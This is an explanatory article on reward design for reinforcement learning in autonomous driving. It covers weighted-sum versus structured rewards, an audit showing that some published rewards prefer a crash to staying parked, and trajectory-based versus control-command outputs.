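# Structured and Unstructured Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving

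## How driving agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score called the reward. Researchers use it to train driving agents, the programs that decide how an automated vehicle moves. Most of the training happens in simulation, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the formula that calculates the reward (the reward function) largely determines how the agent drives.

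A reward formula for driving is hard to write because the aims of driving conflict. A car should reach its destination, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable. Most published reward functions score each aim separately and add up the scores. Critics call such rewards unstructured because a sum does not show which aim takes priority when two conflict, and they want the priorities written down. Other researchers agree that many driving rewards are poor but attribute this to other causes, such as the hints on driving style that designers include in them.

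### One drive across a junction

When a car has to turn left across a junction while a cyclist approaches from the opposite side, the *state* is the whole situation at one instant, including the positions and speeds of the car and cyclist and the colour of the traffic light. A real car never has access to the full state, so the agent works from an *observation*, such as a camera image or a list of nearby objects. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking lightly. The *policy* is the learned mapping from observations to actions, and is now almost always a neural network. After each action, the simulator advances by one time step and returns a *reward*, which is a single number.

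An *episode* is one drive from start to finish. In the experiments in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the driving simulator of the same name, an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit an obstacle or ran out of time. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used time steps of a tenth of a second and episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds, so each episode had 200 to 400 decisions.

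Training tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a drive. Most systems shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Discounting makes delayed rewards worth less, so it can penalize waiting even when the reward function includes no penalty for it. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching the far side of the junction, and γ is 0.99. If the car crosses in 8 seconds, or 80 steps, those points are worth 10 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 4.5 at the start of the drive. If it first waits 5 seconds for the cyclist, they are worth 2.7, which is 1.8 points less. At γ = 0.997, the same wait reduces their value by 1.1 points. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that a task with a natural end should in principle have no discount. Nearly all the driving papers they examined use one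 anyway, because it helps deep neural networks to learn.

At first, a policy acts more or less at random. The agent drives many episodes, estimates how much return usually follows from each situation (the *value function*), and makes actions that did better than this estimate more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very common algorithm, limits how far the policy may move in one update so that a single lucky batch of drives cannot ruin it. PPO is "model-free", meaning that it learns from experience without first building a model of how traffic responds. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers roughly 100 studies, more than 80 per cent of which use model-free methods.

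### Adding up a reward

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into four main groups: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps the same four. A safety term may be a fixed penalty for a collision, or a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. Progress is usually distance covered or speed. Comfort terms penalise harsh acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and rule terms cover such things as leaving the lane or speeding. The usual recipe multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

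r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules

Here is the sum for two time steps of the junction drive, one second apart, with made-up numbers. The last column shows an alternative second step.

| Term | Weight | Step 1: rolls towards the junction | Step 2: turns in front of the cyclist | Step 2, alternative: has braked and waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (−1 if a collision is close) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
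| Progress (metres gained in the step) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Comfort (down to −1 for harsh movement) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Rules (−1 for not giving way) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **2.5** | **0.7** | **−0.5** |

Cutting in front of the cyclist earns a reward of 0.7, while waiting earns −0.5. Doubling the safety weight to 4 lowers the reward for cutting in to −1.3, which makes waiting the better choice. The agent compares total returns rather than single steps, so rewards collected after the wait could also change which choice is better. Still, the ratio between the weights of 2 and 5 reflects how much risk to a cyclist the designer considers acceptable.

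Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded their CARLA agent with the sum of five terms, each based on a change since the previous step. The agent gained 1 point for every metre closer to the goal and 0.05 for every extra kilometre per hour. It lost 0.00002 per unit of collision damage, and up to 2 points each for moving onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Moving the whole car onto the pavement therefore cancelled the reward for two metres of progress.

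The more recent reward of Sisask and colleagues has eight terms. An agent gains 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1. At the highest C, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, which is as much as an agent can gain from the waypoints in a full episode, since there are at most eight. The team draws C and most of the other coefficients at random for each simulated vehicle and gives them to the policy as inputs, so a single network learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly. For testing, they set the coefficients to their maximum.

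### True reward, shaping reward and structure

Some of these terms measure things people care about for their own sake, such as avoiding collisions and reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues call these *true reward*. They call the other terms *shaping reward*, which hints at how to drive well and makes learning easier. For example, a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane is useful most of the time, but passengers don't care about lane position for its own sake. The examples of shaping that Knox and colleagues found in published work include rewards for overtaking, for not changing lanes and for steering straight.

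Designers add shaping because the feedback that matters comes late. An agent that crashes at the far side of a junction has made a hundred or more decisions by then, and it cannot tell from one number at the end which of them was the mistake. Shaping gives it feedback at every step. However, shaping can conflict with the goal, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues repeat an old textbook rule that a reward should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, though they allow exceptions that the designer can justify. They also admit that the boundary is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody has an agreed formula for the true reward of driving. An *outcome reward* follows the rule strictly. It rewards results, such as a route completed without a collision, and prescribes no manoeuvres.

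An *unstructured reward* adds its terms, with or without weights, and doesn't specify which objective takes priority when objectives conflict. A *structured reward* specifies the objectives, their priorities and the conditions under which they apply. Either kind can score only outcomes or also include shaping terms.

Weights express the relative importance of reward terms, but with any finite weights, enough progress can outweigh a near miss. A strict priority on safety rules this out. A weighted sum can have the same effect if the other terms are bounded. For example, if everything except safety can change the return by at most 50 points over an episode, and the smallest safety violation subtracts 51, the sum always puts safety first. However, nothing in the sum shows that this was intended, and the guarantee is lost once someone adds a term or lengthens the episode.

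### Three levels of action

The reward is half of the design. The other half is what the agent gets to decide, and here the literature distinguishes three levels.

An agent's lowest-level actions are *control commands*. In CARLA, these are a steering value from −1 to 1 and throttle and brake values from 0 to 1. Sisask and colleagues' agents choose among 13 steering angles and 7 accelerations every tenth of a second. The highest-level actions are *manoeuvres*, such as "change to the left lane" or "give way", and conventional software works out how to perform them. Between these two levels are *trajectories*, which are short planned paths with timing. Trajectories were long the least common choice. In *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, Zhu and Zhao (2021) counted 42 reinforcement-learning studies, of which 18 used control commands, 16 used manoeuvres, 2 used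 trajectories and 6 used several levels at once.

Frenet coordinates locate a car by its distance along a reference line, usually the lane, and its sideways offset from that line. A *Frenet trajectory* is a path in these coordinates. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines each one by three parameters: the speed v at the end of the path, the sideways offset d at the end, and the time t taken to reach it. This is more compact than having the agent describe a trajectory as a long list of points.

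Say the car has left the junction at 5 metres per second and finds a parked van in its lane. The agent outputs v = 7 metres per second, d = 1.5 metres to the left and t = 3 seconds. A standard formula fills in the rest. For a car that starts in the centre of its lane with no sideways motion, the offset after τ seconds is

d(τ) = 1.5 × (10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵), with x = τ/3

which gives about 0.3 metres after one second, 0.75 at the halfway point and 1.2 after two seconds. The curve begins and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration, so the car does not lurch. A similar smooth curve takes the speed from 5 to 7, and the car covers about 18 metres of lane in the process. Three numbers have fixed the whole path, and software or a person can check it against the van's position before the car moves. In their experiments Bogdoll and colleagues simplified further: they held v and t constant and let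 the agent choose only d, from a few set values.

A conventional controller then follows the path. Bogdoll and colleagues used a PID controller, which compares where the car is with where it should be and corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller does not learn, and engineers have used such controllers for decades and know how they behave.

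### CARLA, nuPlan and closed-loop evaluation

Studies in this literature often test agents in CARLA or nuPlan. CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders streets, weather, vehicles and pedestrians with a video-game engine, so an agent can drive from simulated camera images. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planner being tested takes over the recorded car and supplies a trajectory, which a controller follows.

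The nuPlan score is itself structured. It multiplies a weighted combination of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Any of these factors can fall to zero, which makes the whole score zero.

*Open-loop* testing compares the planner's output with what the human driver did, and the output never moves the car. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the vehicle's actions change what happens next, so a small steering error at one moment puts it in a worse position at the next. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the benchmark, divides closed-loop tests into two kinds. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if that means driving into the test car. In the reactive version, other vehicles respond, but only crudely.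 They follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles with learned ones.

### Reinforcement learning in driving, 2025 and 2026

Some planners now learn entirely in simulation. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a planner that starts from random behaviour and trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, all built from nuPlan recordings. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy it. The planner averaged 93.57 out of 100 on nuPlan's closed-loop tests, higher than a replay of the human drivers' recorded routes. However, the tests closely resemble its training, because the training traffic follows an approximation of the car-following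 rule used by the benchmark's reactive traffic.

For real roads, Xiaomi's team use a different set-up called self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive other cars in the scene. The surrounding traffic then improves along with the learner, so the exercises get harder without anyone designing them (*TerraZero*, 2026). Gigaflow, the best-known self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Its performance has been hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method with much smaller networks and a map of Tartu, Estonia, and their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93.

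The third use is to refine a model that has already been trained. Many current driving models first learn to imitate recordings of human drivers. These recordings contain few examples of recovery, so small errors build up in closed-loop driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for improving such models after imitation, including reinforcement learning.

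All three uses need a reward, and researchers disagree about what it should look like and what the agent should output:

- Critics of unstructured rewards argue that a hand-tuned sum can make a crash pay better than waiting.
- Critics of raw control commands want agents to output plans that people can inspect.
- A rulebook, meaning a set of driving rules with an order of priority, could go inside the reward.
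- Objectives could stay separate, with the agent satisfying the most important first or treating safety as a hard limit.
- Expert hints may be harmless if they take a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.
- A simple outcome reward may be enough, given sufficient training.
- Developers of current driving models often rely on benchmark scores, or on rewards learned from human judgements.

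## The case against unstructured rewards

The most detailed evidence against hand-tuned sums is an audit by Knox and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. It covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen are all the team could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six come from venues that specialise in driving. The team arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for closer study and reconstructed their reward functions in full, usually by writing to the authors.

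They then applied eight "sanity checks", most of which need only the reward formula and some arithmetic. Each check looks for one problem:

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong preference order: the return is higher for a drive that people agree is worse.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: driving pays even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
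4. Loopholes: a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, and the reward pays for it.
5. Missing outcomes: the reward leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' experience.
6. Overlapping terms: two terms measure the same outcome and count it twice.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well.
8. Incomplete description: the paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

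Failing any of the first five checks reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. In the preprint, Knox and colleagues also counted missing outcomes as a warning.

### Hints without a guarantee

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. For example, one reward penalised the car for having its turn signal on. Eight of the ten papers studied more closely used shaping, but none of them said which terms were the true reward and which were shaping terms. None guaranteed that the shaping was harmless either, although techniques such as potential-based shaping provide such a guarantee.

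One of the eight teams reported that its racing agent could not find the fastest line round a track, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the middle. Such damage is easy to miss because hints in the reward often speed up learning, which looks like success, while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. Most of the teams also evaluated their agents by measures other than return, so a reader cannot tell whether a crash came from poor learning or from the reward itself.

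True outcomes can also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use, for instance, discourages accelerating even when that would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would hardly ever matter in such a case, because the collision penalty would be far larger. The total reward still measures what people want when an agent uses more fuel to be safer, whereas an agent that gives up safety to stay in the middle of the lane raises its total and leaves people worse off. Their answer works only if the weights are right, and the next two checks suggest that they were not.

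### Crash or stay parked

To test the preference order, the team compared two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the second. The comparison is possible for nine of the ten rewards (collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth paper's simulator), and under seven of those nine, the drive that ends in a crash earns more.

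| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, CIRL agent | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, camera-based agent | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, two-level planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway lane changes | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
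| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

These returns are undiscounted and rest on assumptions about speed and route length, such as a one-kilometre route for most of the town driving. Knox and colleagues mistakenly print −516 for the crash in the crowd; their formula gives −2,342, which also fits the rest of their calculation. They add that nobody should hold the racing game to real-world safety standards.

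The reasons for the wrong order vary. In the original CARLA reward, the car earns 500 points for the first 500 metres. The team assumes collision damage ranges from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car deducts 0.00002 points. The two-level planner loses 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. While it stands still, it also loses points every second for missing its target speed.

Discounting would not fix the seven rewards. In each, a moving car gets more reward than a parked one from the first seconds, and discounting makes the later crash count for less.

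The result is somewhat less damning than it sounds because all nine rewards score the completed drive highest, so an agent that can finish safely still earns the most by doing so. A crash ends the episode, and losing the reward it would have collected afterwards acts as a hidden penalty. But this penalty shrinks as the agent nears the goal, which designers probably did not intend. Under the CARLA reward, a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route forfeits 500 points of progress, while a crash ten metres before the goal forfeits 10.

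### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two rewards, those for the intersection and the crowd, score the crash lower than staying parked. For these two, the team asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice.

Suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At the *indifference point*, the average return from setting off equals the return from staying parked:

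G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(crash))

For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, and the trip with the crash adds half a trip's distance. If a full trip is L kilometres long, the distance per crash at the indifference point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

For example, a reward might give the car one point per kilometre and deduct 10 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, staying parked returns 0, completing the trip returns 10, and crashing halfway returns 5 − 10 = −5. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of completing the trip, p, is 5/15, or one completed trip for every two crashes. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres, or 10 kilometres per crash. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than once every 10 kilometres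 does better to drive than to stay parked.

The 10-point penalty matches the 10 kilometres because a car that covers D kilometres and crashes N times earns D − 10N points, which is zero when D/N is 10. At one point per kilometre, the collision penalty equals the number of kilometres per crash above which the total reward is positive, whatever the length of the trip. If the penalty were only 4, the drive that ends in a crash would earn 5 − 4 = 1 point, and the reward would fail the parked-car test as well.

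The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. With the returns in the table, p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so a crash every 0.11 kilometres is acceptable under this reward. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, a crash every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used American statistics on police-reported crashes to estimate the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied the overall rate for that age group, which has the most crashes per kilometre of any, by 37. The result is roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres, and none of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. Under the crowd reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. A reward of one point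 per kilometre would need a collision penalty of about 2,000 points to require driving as safe as theirs.

The comparison with human drivers is rough because people drive most of their kilometres on easier roads than an intersection or a crowd, and many minor bumps are never reported to the police. Crashes per trip are a safer measure. The intersection reward allows about one crash in every six attempts to cross, and the crowd reward about one in 26, rates that would be alarming on any road.

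The results also depend on the score for a parked car, which the team penalised for every second until the time limit. If a car that never sets off scored zero instead, the intersection figure would rise only to 0.26 kilometres. The result for the crowd reward would change completely, because even a completed drive returns −31, so the car would score higher by never leaving.

### Waiting behind an obstacle

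The parked car is an artificial case, since people who switch on a driving agent want to go somewhere. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a more natural case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalties for making no progress add up until the agent would lose less reward by crashing than by continuing to wait. They credit this example to Knox and colleagues, whose own test uses the parked car.

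Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points for each time step it waits and 50 points for a crash, which ends the episode. Waiting for 500 steps, or 50 seconds at a tenth of a second per step, then carries the same penalty as crashing. If an obstacle will stay in its way for longer than that, the agent maximises its return by driving into it.

A discount factor hides this flaw. At γ = 0.99, the cost of waiting for ever is

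0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

The total can never reach 50, so the agent waits. Discounting discouraged waiting in the junction example, but here it encourages waiting because the future holds only penalties. The reward is still flawed, however. If someone later raises γ to 0.999 so that the agent plans further ahead, the cap on the total rises to 100, and waiting more than 693 steps, or about 69 seconds, incurs a larger penalty than crashing. A short time limit also hides the flaw, because no training episode lasts long enough to reveal it.

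One of the audited rewards has this flaw even with discounting. The roundabout reward subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so before discounting, standing still for ten seconds is penalized as much as a crash. The discount factor is 0.99, but it applies only once per decision, every 0.4 seconds, so the total penalty for waiting can approach 40 points. If an obstacle stays until the end of the episode, crashing brings a smaller penalty than waiting when more than about 12 seconds remain. This may not hold if the obstacle soon moves away, because the car can earn up to 4.9 points per tenth of a second once it drives on.

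### Would heavier penalties stop the car from moving?

There is a serious argument against the obvious fix of penalizing crashes more heavily. Every agent drives badly at first. If the collision penalty is very large, the agent correctly learns that it is not good enough to drive, so it stops moving and never collects the experience it needs to improve.

Suppose again that the reward is one point per kilometre, and that a beginner crashes every 500 metres. With a penalty of 10 per crash, the beginner gains 1 point and loses 20 for each kilometre, so it scores better by staying parked. With a penalty of 2,000, driving scores better than staying parked only for an agent that can already cover more than 2,000 kilometres between crashes. On this view, the penalties in published rewards are low so that agents can learn, and it is a mistake to interpret them as judgements about acceptable risk.

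Knox and colleagues reply that designers can get an agent moving in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Designers can also write down the true penalty but train with a smaller one that grows as the agent improves. In the example, the penalty could start below 0.5, where even the beginner gains by driving, and rise to 2,000 as crashes become rarer. Because the reduction is temporary, the final policy is still held to the full penalty.

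They also argue that a fixed, lenient penalty suits only one level of skill. A penalty that is right for a beginner is far too small for a competent driver, and a description of the task should not depend on who is attempting it.

The logic seems sound, but the audit includes no experiment that trains an agent this way, and the team list one as future work. A milder form of the problem does occur in practice. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Li, Jin and colleagues warn that combining shaping terms with safety terms can leave an agent trailing slowly behind other vehicles indefinitely.

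### Loopholes, gaps and overlaps

The best-known loophole in reinforcement learning is an agent that keeps circling to collect the same progress reward. Knox and colleagues suggest testing for subtler loopholes by taking a drive that contains a bad habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and comparing the two returns. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had found and patched them during tuning, but the racing car that kept to the middle of the track was exploiting a minor one.

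To look for missing outcomes, the team listed eight that a driving reward should cover: progress to the destination, driving time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. All ten rewards in the closer study lacked at least one. The team admit that this is their most subjective result, because a penalty for acceleration, for example, could count as partly covering both fuel use and comfort.

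Overlaps are harder to spot. A reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. Deleting either term would remove more than the overlap, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. In the roundabout example, nobody could work out when crashing gives a higher return than waiting unless they knew the time step and the discount factor.

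### Tuning by trial and error

The eight teams that told the auditors how they had designed their rewards had all followed much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

Knox and colleagues object that the reward defines the problem, and that a designer should not change the problem to suit one solution. The practical risk is overfitting. Weights that produce good driving with one algorithm, training length and set of roads may not do so when any of these changes. Designers probably also train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find behaviour that they never saw in the trials. If a paper then compares several algorithms, the one used to tune the weights has an unfair advantage.

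The team accepts trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune shaping terms if they keep them separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of the solution. They may also revise the true reward when they learn more about what they want by watching an agent. For example, a designer who sees an agent brake late and frighten its passengers has learned that comfort involves more than low acceleration.

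When the audit appeared, its authors knew of no research on the consequences of the practice, so they based their case against it on reasoning and on how common it was.

### Wrong weights or the wrong kind of formula?

A sum could pass most of these checks if its weights were right. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that the terms need no weights. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. Governments use this kind of figure to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. If a passenger values a kilometre of travel at one dollar and one crash in 200 kills someone (both made-up numbers), the average crash costs $58,000 in deaths alone. Driving then breaks even at one crash per 58,000 kilometres, a far longer distance than under any reward in the audit.

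Other outcomes are hard to assign a reward value. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which have no common unit. Even progress is hard to score. If each part of the route earns the same reward, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although the team would much rather use the second.

Abouelazm and colleagues go further and criticise the summing of reward terms itself, because a sum sets no priorities among them. Of the papers in their 2024 review, 13 simply add the terms and nine more use weights set by hand. They argue that hand-set weights help somewhat, but that there is little guidance on how to choose them and the best values may change with the situation or manoeuvre.

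Even a plain sum of rewards has implicit weights, set by the units of its terms. Every tenth of a second, the CIRL agent received a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 kilometres per hour that is 600 points per second, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian cancelled the reward from a sixth of a second of driving, not counting the reward the agent lost because the crash cut the drive short. If the designers had measured speed in metres per second, the same penalty would have cancelled the reward from 3.6 times as much driving.

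The reviewers' second complaint is that rewards ignore the driving context. Designers write separate rewards for merging, lane changes and city streets, and none of the reviewed papers adapted its reward to the context. A fixed target speed, for instance, is usually based on the speed limit and does not change with rain or heavy traffic. The reviewers also found no reward that could relax one traffic rule when a more important one requires it.

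They also found no shared definitions. Existing industry standards for safety do not say what a safety reward should measure, and the main comfort standard concerns vibrations in the passenger's spine. Each team therefore invents its own terms, sometimes badly:

- A flat collision penalty treats a slow bump and a fast impact with a pedestrian alike.
- A reward for speed or distance can pay a car for driving away from its destination.
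- A penalty for hard braking can discourage an emergency stop.
- Nine of the papers have no comfort term at all.

More carefully designed terms would fix most of the problems on this list, even if the reward remained a sum. The lack of priorities and context is a stronger reason to use a different kind of formula. The reviewers propose rulebooks to handle priorities and *reward machines* to handle context. A reward machine divides a task into stages, such as approaching a junction, waiting and crossing, and gives each stage its own reward and its own conditions for moving to the next.

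### Practice in 2025

The audited papers date from 2017 to 2020, so they provide little evidence about current practice. Two reviews from 2025 suggest that the basic approach is still in use. Li and colleagues report that most studies still combine their terms in a weighted sum. They repeat the advice to reward outcomes only, but conclude that shaping still works well enough to keep until a better method is available, as long as designers check for side effects.

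Delavari and colleagues list the reward terms used in the roughly 100 CARLA studies they reviewed. About 70 studies penalise collisions and about 60 reward a suitable speed. Nearly 40 penalise straying from the centre of the lane or the planned path, a typical shaping term, while only about 25 reward reaching the goal, which is the purpose of the trip. The counts include older papers and omit the sizes of the weights, so they cannot show whether the trend is improving or how many of these rewards would still favour a crash over staying parked.

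However, there are now more alternatives. Li and colleagues describe systems that learn the weights from expert driving, estimate the value of each objective separately, or switch rewards according to context. Other researchers have returned to very simple rewards based on completing the route. In some recent work, language models write the reward function and revise it based on training results. This automates the trial and error but doesn't remove the risk of overfitting.

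### Checking rewards automatically

The eight checks take patience and judgement, and nobody can examine every traffic situation by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic system for validating driving rewards. They suggest starting from software that generates dangerous scenarios, which could show where a reward leads an agent into an accident.

Another approach is *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a mathematical model can reach and tests whether a given property always holds. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) applies it with a tool that translates traffic scenarios into models for the checker UPPAAL. Before training, the checker can establish whether a safe route exists, and whether the sensors are accurate enough and the time steps short enough to find it. It can also identify which actions are safe in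 each state, so that the agent chooses only from those as it learns.

Gu also uses *reward automata*, which express the reward as states with transitions between them, so that designers can analyse it together with the model of the car. Gu reports that reward automata greatly improve learning, especially when the agent has several objectives.

The blocked car shows how such a check could work. A small automaton needs three states: driving, blocked and crashed. The car loses 0.1 points for each step in the blocked state and 50 for the transition from blocked to crashed. A designer could use the checker to test whether the car can ever lose more than 50 points while blocked. Without a time limit, this happens after 501 steps, and the checker would produce that sequence as a counterexample. With a limit of 400 steps, the car can't lose that much. The designer would learn before training that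 the reward has a flaw and that the time limit was hiding it.

The designer still has to think of the question, and the answer applies only to the model. Real steering and acceleration vary continuously, and no algorithm can decide in general which states such a system can reach, so Gu approximates steering and acceleration with many small discrete steps. Gu also found, in experiments with an earlier version of the tool, that the time needed to compute a safe strategy grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

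## The case against raw control commands

Even with a flawless reward, an engineer would want to inspect what a trained agent is about to do. That is difficult with most driving agents. In most of the CARLA studies that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, the network's output directly controls the simulator's steering, throttle and brake. A steering value applies only to the next fraction of a second and doesn't show where the car will be three seconds later.

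Coad, Qiao and Dolan (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Self Driving*, object that nobody knows how a network that outputs raw control commands will steer until it produces the next one. They argue that vetoing a bad command would not help, because a car at speed cannot stop or swerve instantly. They also say that these agents steer jerkily, are hard to debug and must issue commands at a high, steady rate, so any delay in the system can disrupt the driving.

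Their claim about vetoes is too strong. Software can simulate an emergency stop from the position a command would put the car in, and block the command if the stop would end in a collision. Gu's model checker also restricts an agent to safe actions. But many traffic rules apply to a whole manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and software cannot test a manoeuvre against them from its first tenth of a second alone.

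### One lane change in two formats

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) on a straight motorway and moves 3.5 metres left into the next lane over 4 seconds. As a Frenet trajectory, the manoeuvre is v = 20, d = 3.5 and t = 4. The formula given earlier for sideways offset gives the path, and geometry gives the angle of the front wheels, assuming the axles are 2.8 metres apart.

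| Time | Planned offset to the left | Angle of the front wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0° |
| 1 s | 0.36 m | 0.49° left |
| 2 s | 1.75 m | 0° |
| 3 s | 3.14 m | 0.49° right |
| 4 s | 3.50 m | 0° |

A trajectory planner supplies all the offsets at the start, whereas an agent that uses control commands supplies wheel angles one at a time, every tenth of a second. Two seconds into the lane change, the car is astride the lane marking with its wheels straight, as they would be if it were driving along the middle of its lane. The wheel angle at one second would also keep a car in its lane on a left-hand bend with a radius of 325 metres. A single wheel angle is therefore not enough to distinguish a lane change from lane keeping.

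A rule might forbid a car from entering a lane less than 20 metres in front of a faster vehicle. In this example, another car is 30 metres behind in the left lane and closing at 10 metres per second. If the first car is 1.8 metres wide, its planned path crosses the lane marking after 1.4 seconds, when the gap will be 16 metres. Software can therefore reject the plan before the wheels turn. The first steering commands, by contrast, are small fractions of a degree and look like ordinary lane-keeping.

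### The plan, the reason and the rule

People use the word "interpretable" for several different things that they might want to read:

- The *plan* is where the car will go over the next few seconds, such as 3.5 metres to the left in 4 seconds.
- The *reason* is whatever in the present scene led to that choice, such as a slow lorry ahead.
- The *rule* is the general procedure by which the policy decides. An example would be to change lanes whenever the vehicle ahead is much slower and the next lane has a gap of at least 40 metres.

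Software that checks a manoeuvre needs the car's plan. An accident investigator would also want the reason for the plan, and a regulator deciding whether to approve the car would want the rule it follows, because the rule covers untested situations too. The methods in this section differ in which of these they supply.

| Method | Plan | Reason | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with control commands | No | No | No |
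| Neural network with planned trajectories | Yes | No | No |
| Small decision tree with control commands | No | Yes, for each command | Yes |
| Small decision tree that also predicts its next commands | Partly | Yes, for each command | Yes |
| Bird's-eye map drawn from a network's internal state | No | Only what the network has detected | No |
| Attention weights | No | Disputed | No |

### Learning to output trajectories

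Coad and colleagues believed they were the first to use model-free reinforcement learning for trajectory planning in self-driving. Their method divides the road ahead into a grid whose cells mark obstacles and speed limits. The agent receives this grid along with its own speed and sideways position. For each of the next three rows of cells, it chooses a sideways shift and a change of speed, so a plan consists of six numbers. A PID controller then follows the path.

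Before the car moves, a safety check finds the collision-free path closest to the agent's proposal. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, the car follows the proposal. Otherwise it follows the safe path. If no safe path exists, the check calls for an emergency stop. The tolerance is a weak point because a path close to a safe one may not be safe itself. It is set at 0.5, which appears to mean half a lane's width for the sideways position.

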